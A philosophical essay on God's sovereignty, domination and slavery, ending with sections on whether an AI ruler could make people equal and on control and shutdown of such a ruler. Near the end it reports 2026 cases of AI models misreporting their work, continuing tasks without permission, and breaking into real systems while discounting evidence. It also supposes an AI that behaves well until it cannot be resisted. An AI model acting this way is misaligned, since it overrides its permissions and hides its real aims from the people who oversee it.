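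On this view, an Israelite has no right to own anyone, even with that person's consent, because he is himself a slave of God. The rabbis condemned the slave who chose to stay with his master, which is rather harsh, since Exodus says that a slave who leaves may have to abandon his wife and children to the master. But they didn't forbid the choice, and a slave who made it had his ear pierced and remained a slave.

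### Who counts as God's servant

The argument against human masters has three premises: everyone belongs to God, what belongs to God can't belong to anyone else without God's permission, and God hasn't given permission. Most defenders of kings and slavery have disputed the third, and Leviticus partly supports them. A few lines after protecting Israelites from slavery, God allows them to buy slaves from the surrounding nations, keep them for ever and leave them to their children.

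The Talmud takes the same approach. Straight after the passage about the ear, the rabbis discuss how a buyer acquires a "Canaanite" slave, meaning any non-Jewish one, and compare him to an inherited field. They also recognize that he has a will of his own. A buyer can acquire an animal by calling it, but not an adult slave, because a slave who comes when called "walks by his own will". The medieval commentator Rashi explains the name "Canaanite" by noting that Genesis calls Canaan a "slave of slaves", the position Yohanan thought God had ruled out for Israelites.

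The exception fits God's reason for claiming the Israelites, which is that he rescued them from Egypt. A claim based on rescue protects only the people rescued. Locke's workmanship argument covers everyone because it bases God's claim on creation. But even that argument can still leave some people unprotected if God can grant exceptions, and on Alimi's reading, Augustine used such an exception to defend slavery.

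### No king but God

Biblical writers used similar reasoning against kings. In USCCB's *Judges*, the Israelites offer to make Gideon and his descendants their rulers after he defeats the Midianites. He refuses and tells them, "The LORD must rule over you." He then asks every man for a gold ring from the plunder and uses the gold, about 1,700 shekels, to make an ephod, an object that other biblical stories connect with consulting God. He puts it in his home town, where the people worship it.

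Gideon turned down the crown and kept a means of consulting God in his own town. He could already use force against other Israelites without the title. On the way back from the war, he had beaten the elders of one town and killed the men of another because they refused to feed his troops.

Later the elders of Israel ask the prophet Samuel for a king, so they can be like other nations. In Sefaria's *Shmuel I.8*, God tells Samuel that the people are rejecting God as their king, rather than rejecting Samuel. Samuel warns them that a king will take their sons for his chariots, their daughters for his kitchens and a tenth of their flocks, and that "you shall become his slaves". The Hebrew word for slaves is the one God uses in Leviticus. The people insist, and God tells Samuel to give them a king.

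The elders who asked Samuel for a king had a reasonable complaint. Samuel was old, and the sons he had appointed as judges took bribes. The practical alternative to a king was rule by these judges, so having no king but God had not kept the Israelites from being ruled by other people.

### How the argument reached politics

In Deuteronomy 17, God says that the Israelites may have a king if they choose the right sort, which is hard to reconcile with his anger at the elders who asked Samuel for one. According to Nelson's *The Hebrew Republic* (2010), interpreters usually explained this by saying that the elders had asked for the wrong kind of king, or had asked at the wrong time or in the wrong way. None of these explanations made monarchy wrong in itself. European writers had learned from Aristotle that monarchies, aristocracies and republics could all be legitimate, even if one was better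 than another.

Eric Nelson, a political theorist at Harvard, argues that this changed when Protestant scholars learned Hebrew. They began to read the Hebrew Bible as a constitution that God had designed for a state, and used rabbinic commentaries to work out the details. One of these, the Midrash on Deuteronomy, treats the Israelites' request for a king as a kind of idolatry, because it puts a man in God's place. John Milton used this reading in 1651 to defend the execution of Charles I. He and his followers concluded that monarchy was always illegitimate, a claim Nelson thinks was new. Thomas Paine was still using the argument against George III in 1776.

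Nelson gives the jubilee a similar role in economics. Roman authors had taught Europeans that redistributing land destroys republics. But in Leviticus, God forbids families to sell their fields permanently, because the land is his and they are only "strangers and settlers" on it. The Dutch scholar Petrus Cunaeus noticed in 1617 that this resembled the widely deplored Roman land laws. If God had approved of such laws, the Roman authors must have been wrong to condemn them.

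The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Hebrew Republic* praises the book but questions whether rabbinic texts really produced these ideas. It suggests that the Protestant scholars had read little that a twelve-year-old in a traditional Jewish school wouldn't know, and that they were moved more by their own fantasies about ancient Israel. The rabbis also disagreed about kings, so Christians could choose whichever view suited them. The New Republic's *Modern Times* points out that in the Talmud, Rabbi Yehudah makes appointing a king a duty, and that his view prevails in Jewish law.

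Those objections concern where Milton found his argument. The argument itself seems to count against Parliament too, because if a king usurps God's place, several hundred members ought to usurp it as well. Nelson's paraphrase of Milton, reported in Middlebury's *The Biblical Argument Against Kings*, suggests an answer: the idolatry lies in having a king who demands worship and honours fit for a god. Members of Parliament don't usually demand those, but a modest king might not either, and Milton would then need another reason to remove him.

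Milton's best-known statement of the principle is in Book XII of *Paradise Lost* (The Milton Reading Room, *XII.33*). The archangel Michael shows Adam the future, including Nimrod, the first tyrant. Adam is appalled and says that God gave people dominion over animals, "but Man over men / He made not Lord". He adds that God reserved that title for himself and left "human from human free".

Michael agrees but heavily qualifies the point. He says that since the Fall, people have let their passions govern their reason, so God justly subjects them to violent rulers, though the rulers have no excuse. He adds that some nations sink so low that losing their liberty is no wrong. His example is the descendants of Noah's disrespectful son, who are cursed to be "Servant of Servants". Within forty lines, Milton has said both that God made no man lord over others and that one people deserved to serve.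 The Notre Dame reviewer notes that Europeans also appealed to the Bible to justify enslaving the "Sons of Ham".

### Does human equality need God?

Locke turned the idea of a common master into a general theory of equality. In *God, Locke, and Equality* (2002), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron separates policies that aim at equality, such as equalising incomes, from the basic equality that makes people one another's equals in the first place. He complains that his colleagues write constantly about such policies but almost never explain basic equality. Locke had to explain it because respectable opinion in his day was closer to Filmer's. Waldron says basic equality was "an axiom of theology" for Locke.

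It is difficult to say which creatures are equals because Locke also denied that humanity is a real species with a natural boundary, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *God, Locke and Equality* notes. Waldron's solution relies on the ability to think in general ideas, which Locke thought would make even a monkey subject to the moral law. According to First Things' *Servants of One Sovereign Master*, Waldron thinks this ability matters because anyone who has it can work out that God exists, and can therefore answer to God's commands. Such a being is God's servant, so others may not destroy or exploit it.

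This allows for some people being much cleverer than others. A professor and a farmhand who can both grasp that there is a God are equally God's servants, even if one reasons much better than the other.

Without God, it is harder to explain why differences in ability above some minimum shouldn't count. VoegelinView's *One Another's Equals* describes a later book in which Waldron considers other possible grounds for equality, such as feeling pain, using language or having a sense of justice. People have all of these to different degrees. Waldron's solution is John Rawls's idea of a range property, which applies equally to everything within a range. For example, Columbus is in the middle of Ohio and Cincinnati is just inside the border, but both are fully in Ohio.

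A range property needs a reason for where its border lies. For Locke, the reason is that creatures within the border can answer to God. A secular philosopher could say instead that anyone who can understand an order and object to it is owed a justification, as Alimi's Morlocks seem to be. People who object more eloquently aren't owed more justification. This seems a reasonable way to draw the border without mentioning God.

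Waldron remains less confident. His 2005 *Response to critics* repeats the suggestion that people should still take seriously the view that basic equality needs something like religious support. But religious support didn't make Locke reliable on equality. Waldron admits that Locke "flinched" when he gave husbands authority over their wives by default and treated criminals as beasts. Locke also accepted slavery in a text of 1669, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Locke*. He may have partly changed his mind by the time the *Two Treatises* appeared twenty years later, but that book still permits enslaving unjust aggressors.

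### Qutb's revolution

Sayyid Qutb (1906–1966), an Egyptian writer and one of the most influential Islamists, drew more radical conclusions from a similar premise. In *Milestones* (1964), he argues that the Arabs of Muhammad's time reacted so angrily to the statement that there is no deity except God because they understood what it implied. If sovereignty belonged only to God, then priests, tribal leaders, the rich and the rulers had stolen theirs and would have to give it back.

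Muslims traditionally used the word *jahiliyya* for ignorance of God's guidance, especially before Islam. Muqtedar Khan explains that Qutb redefined it as the sovereignty of man over man, which exists wherever some people make laws and standards for others. Few governments could have avoided *jahiliyya* by that definition, and Qutb thought his whole environment was *jahiliyya*, including much of what Muslims called Islamic culture.

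Yet Qutb's own programme gave some people a special position. He says approvingly that the first converts broke with their old society and transferred all their loyalty to a new community and a "new leadership". Majalla quotes him as saying that he wrote the book for an awaited "vanguard". Khan denies that Qutb wanted a few militants to impose Islamic law on everyone, since Qutb thought the law should wait until every member of the community had submitted to God. That is a real restriction, but someone would still have to judge whether the members had submitted, and what God's law required of them on matters that the Qur'an doesn't mention.

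### Who speaks for God?

Rulers have often claimed that God appointed them. Milton's Nimrod claims "second Sovrantie" from Heaven and accuses others of rebellion. England's Stuart kings taught that God appoints monarchs, and Filmer gave them a biblical pedigree. After Charles I's execution, a pamphlet supposedly written by him persuaded many readers that he had died a martyr. Clergy have made similar claims for popes, bishops and councils.

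Believers usually reply that these people abused the idea of God's rule. If only God may rule, then a king who passes off his own wishes as God's is doing what the idea forbids. Some historical evidence supports this reply. Milton used God's sovereignty against Charles, and Qutb used it against the Egyptian government, which hanged him. Both sides in England's civil war appealed to God, so the doctrine can hardly have favoured only kings.

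Obedience to God still seems to lead to some human rule. A commandment against stealing doesn't settle whether a farmer who digs a deep well has stolen his neighbour's water. God rarely answers such questions directly, so a judge has to, and the judge's reading of God's law becomes the law the farmers live under.

Divine sovereignty, like every legal system, depends on interpreters. Citizens who dislike a court's reading of an ordinary statute can ask parliament to change the statute, but nobody can amend God's law. Someone who disagrees with a bishop about that law can also easily look like an enemy of God, a risk that people who dispute a tax tribunal's ruling don't face. Placing the interpreters of God's law beyond challenge is an abuse of divine sovereignty, but one that it makes unusually easy.

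Believers have tried to limit the interpreters' power. In a story from the Talmud, a voice from heaven backs Rabbi Eliezer in a legal dispute. Rabbi Joshua answers that the law is no longer in heaven, and the majority overrules Eliezer. This rule stops anyone from winning a dispute by claiming a private message from God. But only scholars count toward the majority. The Notre Dame reviewer says that a serious rabbinic education takes ten to fifteen years, at fourteen hours a day, and that most native Hebrew speakers can barely decipher a line of the most advanced texts.

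Protestants instead gave everyone a Bible in their own language. Milton took this seriously, although the archangel Michael in *Paradise Lost* says that no one can reach God "Without Mediator". Michael means that Moses, who carried God's words to the frightened Israelites, foreshadowed Christ, so believers need no bishop between them and God. This considerably weakens the bishops' authority, but two sincere readers can still disagree about what Christ wants, and if they need a binding answer, they will have to get it from a third person.

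### Could an AI make people equal?

Replacing human rulers with an AI would answer much of Kolodny's complaint about the state, but having the same master doesn't automatically make people equal. American slave-owners often appointed some slaves as drivers, who whipped the others. For an AI's rule to protect people from one another, everyone would have to be equally subject to it, no human could have privileged access to it or control over it, and it could have no human deputies with power of their own.

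If God made everything, everyone is subject to God by nature, and nobody can buy an exemption or escape by moving abroad. Equal subjection doesn't guarantee equal treatment, as Calvin's doctrine of election shows. An AI's jurisdiction would extend only as far as people or the AI itself took it, so its charter would have to cover its own engineers, the generals and the owners of its data centres. If only one country adopted it, foreigners would be in the position of the Canaanites in Leviticus. The AI might protect its citizens well from each other while helping them exploit everyone else.

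Nobody can retrain or unplug an all-powerful God either, but anyone who could secretly alter an AI's goals would have some control over it. Engineers might try to lock everybody out, including themselves, but then nobody could repair a serious fault. Requiring a referendum before any retraining would be safer and would share control equally, though citizens would then keep some of the final authority, as they would if they could dismiss the AI.

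God wasn't thought to give everyone equal access, and most believers have relied on reports from prophets such as Moses. An AI could give more equal access by explaining its laws to every citizen directly, in any language and at any hour.

Even so, human interpreters could regain power. Suppose the AI orders a town to evacuate, and an hour later its engineers announce that the order came from a software fault. The residents could ask the AI whether the order was real, but a faulty AI might wrongly confirm it. If they have to take the engineers' word, the engineers have much the same power as priests who could declare a prophecy false.

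An all-powerful God doesn't need deputies, but the God of the Bible uses them constantly. An AI would probably need police officers, inspectors and technicians, at least at first. It could supervise them far better than Samuel supervised his sons, by checking every decision they made and reversing the corrupt ones the same day. It might eventually replace them with robots. People would then need to be sure that only the AI could give the robots orders.

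An AI that met all these conditions would make people equal to one another. The hardest condition to meet would be freedom from secret human control. But people can be equal under one master and still be slaves, as when a plantation owner treats all his slaves alike and puts none of them in charge of the others.

People can also be equals without a common ruler who makes their decisions, which is roughly what Locke and Milton had in mind. In their view, God was everyone's master, so no human could claim to be, but he left people to set up their own governments, pass their own laws and dismiss their own officials. A superior artificial ruler would take over those jobs.

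Someone who accepts the religious argument has a further reason to refuse rule by an AI. In *Paradise Lost*, Adam mentions only human lords, but he also says that God reserved the title for himself, which would rule out a machine as well. By Locke's standard, a thinking AI would be a fellow servant of God, however clever it was. Anyone it ruled would be a slave to a slave, which Yohanan thought God had forbidden at Sinai.

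## Is a good ruler whom no one can resist still a master?

Yohanan ben Zakkai thought it shameful to be a slave to a slave, but he saw no shame in being a slave to God. Toni Alimi argues that even slavery to God is a problem, because if classical theism is true, God dominates everyone, and God's kindness doesn't make that just.

His argument has two premises:

- The relationship between God and human beings is one of domination.
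- Relationships of domination are unjust.

If both are true, the relationship between God and human beings is unjust. Alimi offers this as a challenge for classical theists to answer, not as proof that they are wrong about God.

Alimi supports the second premise with the example of slavery. Most people think that even a gentle master wrongs his slaves, but some theories of freedom can't explain why. If people are unfree only when somebody actually interferes with them, a slave whose master leaves her alone is free. If freedom means choosing what is good, which was one of Augustine's senses of the word, a virtuous slave is free, and many slaves have been virtuous. On a theory of domination, the master wrongs his slaves by having the power to interfere whenever he likes. Alimi doesn't say exactly why that power is unjust, but he only needs readers to agree that it is part of what makes slavery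 unjust.

### Job's accuser and judge

Alimi finds the first premise in the Book of Job. Nobody tells Job that God has let Satan ruin him as a test of his piety. When his friends call his suffering a punishment, he replies in chapter 9, in effect, that he never had a fair trial, because he learned of the charge only while serving the sentence and his prosecutor is also his judge. He says, "I must appeal to my accuser for my right."

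A human court that worked like this would be bad, but Job could flee the country or join a revolt. He can't flee from God or join a revolt against him, and no higher court can hear his appeal.

Alimi suggests three ways in which God's goodness makes Job's position worse. First, a righteous man who believes that God is perfectly good can't accuse God of injustice with a clear conscience, so he loses protest as a way of resisting. Second, nobody looks innocent beside a perfectly good being. Third, if Job has a right to complain only because he is innocent, he may lose that right by complaining, since his friends treat the complaint itself as a sin.

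The last two points depend on disputed readings of a book that also repeatedly calls Job blameless, as Alimi admits. The first point applies more widely. If citizens became convinced that an AI ruler never made mistakes, anyone who objected would seem stupid or dishonest, and might even start to believe it themselves.

### Three tests for a master

The first of three tests that Alimi takes from Pettit is whether the weaker party can effectively contest what the stronger one does. Slaves of human masters sometimes could. The slaves of Haiti overthrew their masters between 1791 and 1803, tens of thousands of American slaves escaped on the Underground Railroad, and British reformers changed the law. None of this would work against a God who is all-powerful, present everywhere and answerable to no one, so by this test God's mastery is more complete than any slave-owner's.

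The second test, common knowledge, is whether people who pay attention to the relationship can tell who has power over whom. Alimi notes that believers have long called themselves slaves of God, and that the names Abdullah, Obadiah and Theodoulos all mean this. He thinks worshippers may be in the best position to know what the relationship is like. But parents who name a son Abdullah are usually proud of the name. It is good evidence that they believe God has complete power over him, which classical theists already accept, but not that they see anything wrong with it.

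The third, the eyeball test, is whether the weaker party can look the stronger one in the eye. Job says he can only beg for mercy, and Augustine told his congregation to plead with God like a slave under the whip. Abraham is bolder. In Genesis, he bargains God down from fifty to ten as the number of righteous people needed to save Sodom. But he calls himself dust and ashes while he bargains, and God could have ended the conversation at any point.

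### Are people like children before God?

Small children can't overrule their parents and are usually better off for it. Perhaps people similarly need a ruler they can't overrule.

Alimi replies that an arrangement can benefit someone and still be unjust. He imagines a slaveholder in the American South who finds an abandoned black girl, takes her home as a slave, feeds her and treats her as gently as he can. Every other available master would be crueller, and if he freed her or smuggled her north, somebody might capture and enslave her again. She has the best life she could reasonably hope for, but her enslavement is still unjust.

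Alimi considers the objection that being a child is nothing like being a slave, and replies that parents' power is harmless only when something restrains it. In Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, Celie's stepfather rapes her and then hands her over to a brutal husband, because nobody can stop him. Alimi takes from the philosopher Thom Brooks the idea that a democratic society can control parents through its laws, even though children have no vote. Nobody can pass laws that bind God. Alimi concludes that having children without such protections would be tragic at best, because it would create an unjust relationship even if it were right on balance. He says the same about God's decision to create people.

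This seems too harsh on some parents. Suppose a loving couple are shipwrecked on an empty island and bring up a daughter there. She has no one to turn to if they become cruel, and she could reasonably regret that, but they don't seem to have wronged her. Pettit says that people can have a complaint about domination without anyone being to blame for it. People can direct that complaint at whoever could put things right, usually the state, but the island has no state.

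God is more like someone who designed the island than like the shipwrecked parents. If classical theism is true, God chose to create people in a world where nothing could protect them from God. Alimi's conclusion is therefore more plausible about God than about the parents. It would also be plausible about engineers who put everyone under an AI's power and left no way to restrain it.

### Can a perfectly good God dominate anyone?

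Perhaps it is bad to be in someone's power only because they might use it badly. A kind human master could stop being kind, but a perfectly good God could not act badly in any circumstances, so being in God's power may not be unjust.

Alimi doesn't think people can use God's goodness to predict what God will do to them. He imagines living outside any legal system with his two children, Jack and Diane, who both need something scarce that they can't share. Diane, who is stronger, grabs it, and he takes it from her and gives it to Jack. He loves Diane, but he has acted against her interests. Likewise, a God who is good to everybody may act against a particular person's interests.

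Many religious explanations of suffering say that this happens. According to one, God lets some people suffer for a greater good. Sceptical theists say that God has reasons people can't understand. The more convincing these explanations are, Alimi argues, the less anyone can know about what a good God has in store for them. The New Testament's Epistle of James likewise tells merchants planning a year's trade that they don't know what will happen tomorrow, and should say "If the Lord wishes" before announcing any plans.

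The example of Jack and Diane shows that a good ruler may harm people, but not that a good ruler may wrong them. If Alimi was right to give the thing to Jack, Diane has lost something she wanted but has no grounds for complaint. Judges regularly act against the interests of debtors and burglars without wronging them. A theist can therefore restate the objection to say that God never interferes with anyone *wrongly*. Alimi would then have to argue that even rightful interference involves domination if nobody else has any control over it.

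Some theologians, including Marilyn Adams and John Roth, think God allows people to protest and even blaspheme. Alimi replies that protest doesn't stop God from doing anything. He also uses the example of the Eloi and the Morlocks to reject the idea that God's higher status justifies God's mastery.

A classical theist who believes that God is just would have to deny that domination is always unjust. Alimi warns that the theist must then also deny that domination is what makes slavery unjust. This may be a smaller concession than he suggests, because slavery is wrong for many reasons. Jake Zuehl, whom Pettit quotes, calls its wrongness "heavily overdetermined". But most of the usual reasons don't apply to the gentle slaveholder's treatment of the foundling, and it still seems wrong. The theist would have to say that it is wrong because the slaveholder's kindness might not last, or because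 he is only her equal and has no business owning her.

### What would free people from God's mastery?

Alimi thinks a solution would require God to give people the power to block what God does to them. It would have to explain how God gives them this power, which people hold it, how they can use it successfully and what happens when they do. It would also have to leave God good, all-powerful, sovereign and dependent on nothing.

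The rabbis who overruled a voice from heaven come fairly close to having the power to resist God. In the Talmud, God laughs and says that his children have defeated him. But the rabbis controlled only the interpretation of the law, and couldn't have stopped a flood or a plague. And if God could take back a power to resist him, people would still have it only by his permission. If he couldn't, there would be something an all-powerful God is unable to do.

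The theist might answer that a perfectly good God can't break a promise either, and that few believers think him less powerful for it. After the flood in Genesis, God promises never to destroy the earth that way again. People who trust God could feel entirely safe from another such flood, but they would still have no control over whether one happened, and Alimi asks for control.

### Friendly machines

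Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people enslaved. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who said that once computers got control, people would survive only if the computers allowed it, and with luck might be kept as pets. Many researchers who take this danger seriously have concentrated on making a future superintelligence friendly, which Sparrow calls the problem of making sure that AI doesn't eat us.

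A friendly AI might interfere with people only when this was good for them, but a benevolent dictator might do the same. It might instead consult people first and do only what they asked, acting as their civil service. Sparrow thinks this is better but still not good enough, because a ruler's power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". The ruler must listen to people, and if they remain unconvinced, they must be able to stop it, by overthrowing it as a last resort. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit anyone who tried to stop it.

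Sparrow argues that even if engineers could guarantee that the AI would never *want* to harm people, it still could if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine, and wonders whether something with such fixed desires would be an agent. Fixing its goals permanently would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

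He expects people to fail the eyeball test as well. Dogs and cats try to please their owners, and people would have the same reason to pander to an AI. He thinks anyone who has been at the mercy of another's whims, including many women and employees, will recognise the situation. He admits there might be circumstances in which people should agree to be an AI's pets, but says they should regard that prospect as a threat and not a promise. If superintelligence is a real possibility, he thinks people should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

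### Should people want to be completely free?

Luck points out that Sparrow's argument seems to work just as well with "God" in place of "AI". God's benevolence wouldn't give people any control over God. They couldn't overthrow God even if God consulted them, and they couldn't look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, which would surprise many believers and atheists who wish God existed.

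Luck mostly has in mind the God of the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne thinks goodness follows from these qualities, because such a being would always know which action was best and have no irrational impulses to keep it from choosing that action. It therefore couldn't have an immoral desire. Luck uses this to answer Sparrow's doubt about whether a being with fixed desires could be an agent. He says most people couldn't want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

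Luck could have further concluded from this that a believer can accept much of Sparrow's case against AI without hoping that God doesn't exist. Sparrow says that people would be free under a being that could not act against their interests, and Swinburne's God comes close to meeting that condition. He doesn't fully meet it, because doing right can mean acting against someone's interests, as with Diane.

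Luck suggests that the believer could instead deny that people should want to be completely free. He describes two futures in which a friendly super-AI helps people invent technologies that transform them, and they gradually become decadent despite the AI's efforts. To protect their life of luxury, they plan to attack every alien civilisation that has a super-AI or is close to having one. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

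The second future is plainly better, even though its AI dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free. They would have as much freedom as possible under a ruler that could interfere but would do so only when it was right. Such a ruler would allow some wrongs that it could prevent. It would stop a parent who burned a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolded a child slightly too harshly.

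Luck compares this with an argument about parents by the philosopher Anca Gheaus. She thinks that removing parents' power to interfere arbitrarily with their children would also destroy the care and intimacy that children need. She concludes that parents should dominate their children, but as little as possible. Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he uses the comparison only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

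Luck's two futures show that it would be good for something to stop humanity, but not that whatever stops it should be outside anyone's control. Police officers stop murderers against their will, and Pettit doesn't count this as domination if citizens share control of the law. In a third possible future, the AI could restrain humanity only under a law that humans and aliens control together. The decadent humans could not veto the AI's decision, because their intended victims would also have a say.

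It might be impossible to set up such an institution in time, especially with aliens who didn't know they were in danger. In that case, an unaccountable AI would be far better than a massacre. But an emergency like this rarely justifies permanent power. Neighbours are grateful to a passer-by who tackles a gunman, but they don't put him in charge of the street. Luck could reply that somebody has to have the power before the emergency begins. That is true, but whoever has it can still be accountable, as a fire brigade is to its town.

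Luck's phrase "dominated for the right reasons" also obscures the difference between using a power and having it. An AI can have a good reason to interfere on a particular day, but it would dominate people even on days when it did nothing. A good reason to stop one attack doesn't show that anyone should permanently have the power to interfere.

The comparison with parents gives Luck even less support. Parents' power ends when their children grow up, and the law limits it until then. Gheaus says parents should dominate their children only as much as their task requires. If the same applies to an AI, it would be hard to justify giving it final authority over everything.

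Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly super-AI would be the right kind of ruler. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reply that his approach is highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and even more so if they don't. The second claim is easy to accept, since people who couldn't understand the AI would struggle to tell whether it was dominating them rightly or wrongly.

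### One in a million

Suppose only one in a million of an AI ruler's decisions wrongfully interferes in somebody's life, a far better record than any human government's. If the AI makes one decision about each of the roughly ten million people in a country the size of Portugal, it can be expected to wrong ten of them. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongs nobody is about one in 22,000.

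An AI's mistakes might not be independent, because the same system would make every decision. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-million chance that training gave the AI a bad goal, which would make all ten million decisions wrongful. The expected number of wrongful decisions is still ten, but there would almost certainly be none, with a tiny chance of a catastrophe. If an AI with a bad goal would behave well until nobody could resist it, a good record up to then would be almost no evidence that its goal was good.

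The God of classical theism has no chance of making a wrongful decision, so the expected number of wrongful decisions is zero no matter how many decisions God makes. Even a small chance of error would add up over many decisions. Believers can be unsure whether such a God exists without thinking that this God might occasionally err.

It would also be very hard to confirm that an AI's failure rate was as low as one in a million. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a test produces no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below three divided by the number of trials. Testers would therefore need about three million trials without a failure. A perfect result in 54,000 trials would show only that the rate was probably below 1 in 18,000, which would still allow more than 500 wrongful decisions in ten million. These estimates also assume that the AI behaves the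 same way in office as in tests.

OpenAI compared its GPT-6 Astra model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation that used more than 54,000 tasks. It reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what people want of the system, and was better at staying within its permissions. This is real progress, but it falls well short of eliminating such behaviour.

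### What developers found in 2026

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but scrapped the release, according to Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

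So someone who had learned to trust one version would have been wrong to assume the next deserved the same trust. Classical theists don't have this worry about God, because they believe God's character can never change.

In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but because of an error the models were online. Anthropic found that the models' reasoning was biased, since they tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. It also found them reckless, since they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults, but its checks before release had not shown that the problem was this severe.

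At first Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they often wrote in their reasoning. It later decided that the models' statements about their beliefs did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. Calvin told believers to rely on what God says about himself, but citizens could not safely rely in the same way on an AI's account of its own motives, even if the AI did not intend to deceive them.

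One of the models stopped its attack when it realised that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic reran the situation, the model usually carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck rather than good character. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour in the real world.

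These models had been told to break into a computer system, not to govern anybody, and Anthropic had switched off some of the safeguards that its released models have. They stuck to the task and didn't try to hide what they had done, and Anthropic thinks they would be unlikely to behave like this in ordinary use. But their fault would be serious in a ruler. They don't seem to have wished anyone harm, but they discounted evidence that would have given them a reason to stop, as a minister determined to build a dam may discount a report that it will crack. An AI that sincerely wanted to help people could do the same.

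OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it and was able to shelve it. If an AI had final authority over public decisions, nobody else could shelve its next version.

### At another's mercy without any risk

Suppose engineers solved all these problems and built an AI that could never do wrong. Republican theorists would say that people were still at its mercy. Pettit argues that people have reason to worry about interference in proportion to how likely it is, but also have a separate reason to object that another agent is in a position to interfere with them at all, however unlikely it is to do so. If he is right, reducing the chance of interference from one in a million to zero affects only the first objection.

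A theist can reply that this makes sense for human rulers but not for God. Pettit says that people need the protection of law because it isn't enough that the powerful "happen to be goodwilled", but God doesn't just happen to be good. Pettit also asks whether an agent could interfere if its will turned that way, and God's will can't turn to wrongdoing. Logicians usually treat an "if" statement with an impossible condition as trivially true, so saying that God could wrong people if he wanted to would be uninformative. The philosopher Wes Morriston has argued that a God who can't do wrong isn't all-powerful. If he is right, that is a problem for classical theism, but it might make God less of a master.

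In a footnote, Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, meaning an unchecked one, from a power of arbitrary interference, where "arbitrary" presumably means something like "unjustified". The God of classical theism has the first power but not the second. Since Pettit defines domination by the first, even a God who could never do wrong would dominate people.

An unchecked power may matter even if its owner can't misuse it, because there is often more than one way to do right. Kolodny's boss, for example, could have fired his employee or kept him without wronging him. Suppose God likewise has sufficient reason to let a woman die at 60 and sufficient reason to let her live to 90. Neither choice would wrong her, but thirty years of her life depend on which one God makes. She is at God's mercy even though there is no chance that God will do wrong.

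Theists could avoid this by saying that there is always a single best action and that God always takes it. God would then have no discretion, but it would be harder to see why anyone should pray for mercy or give thanks for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons to think that God has free will, including that God's actions mean more if they are free. The more freedom theists attribute to God for this reason, the more a person's life depends on what God happens to choose.

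Republican theorists therefore seem right that people can be at the mercy of a ruler who never does wrong. Alimi's second premise requires that this always be unjust, which is less clear. When one person dominates another, they could usually have shared power more equally. If classical theism is true, God didn't take his power from anyone, and people could never have had an equal share of it. Alimi can reply that God didn't have to create people. But that is a complaint about having been created, which is rather different from a slave's complaint that her master has taken something that was hers.

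People under a superior artificial ruler would have a complaint much more like the slave's, even if the AI never did anything wrong. The AI would be exercising powers that people used to have, and they could have kept some or all of them.

An AI could also be subject to the kind of check that Alimi thinks God would have to grant. Rost mentions a theory of government that compares rulers to trustees. A trustee may know far more about investments than the orphan whose money she manages, and the orphan need not have chosen her. But she must act in the orphan's interest, and the arrangement must remain revocable. Rost adds that people must be able to use an override with the abilities they already have. Voters can dismiss a government without understanding its economic policy. A shutdown procedure that required a committee to first win an argument with the AI would not give people the same protection,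 since the AI would nearly always win.

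## Can a self-respecting person accept any superior, even God?

The power to dismiss an artificial ruler would protect people from what it might do to them, but they could still lose self-respect if they spent their lives carrying out a wiser mind's decisions. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that moral agents have to judge for themselves what is right, even when their superior is God.

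### Kant's place for God

Kant argues in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that morality has to be a law that people give themselves. A man who keeps his promises only because God punishes liars has no reason to keep them if the punishments stop. Hope of heaven is no better, since it makes honesty a means to a reward. Autonomy, for Kant, is acting on a law of one's own reason. That law has to be one that every rational being could will, so people can't make up whatever law they like.

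Kant also denies that morality could rest on God's will. If people call God's will good because they already know what goodness is, their morality didn't come from God's will. If they leave goodness out, they are left with a will that wants glory and dominion and has terrifying power, and a system based on that would be the opposite of morality. Even Jesus, Kant says, has to match people's idea of moral perfection before they can recognise him as holy.

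Kant gives God a place in the kingdom of ends, an ideal community whose members never treat one another merely as means. Each member makes the community's laws and must also obey them. The head makes the same laws but is not subject to anyone else's will, and only a being with no needs and unlimited power could be the head. Members who do what God wills are therefore also doing what their own reason requires, so they have no cause to feel lowered. But Kant objected to kneeling or grovelling, even to show reverence for heavenly things, because he considered this contrary to human dignity.

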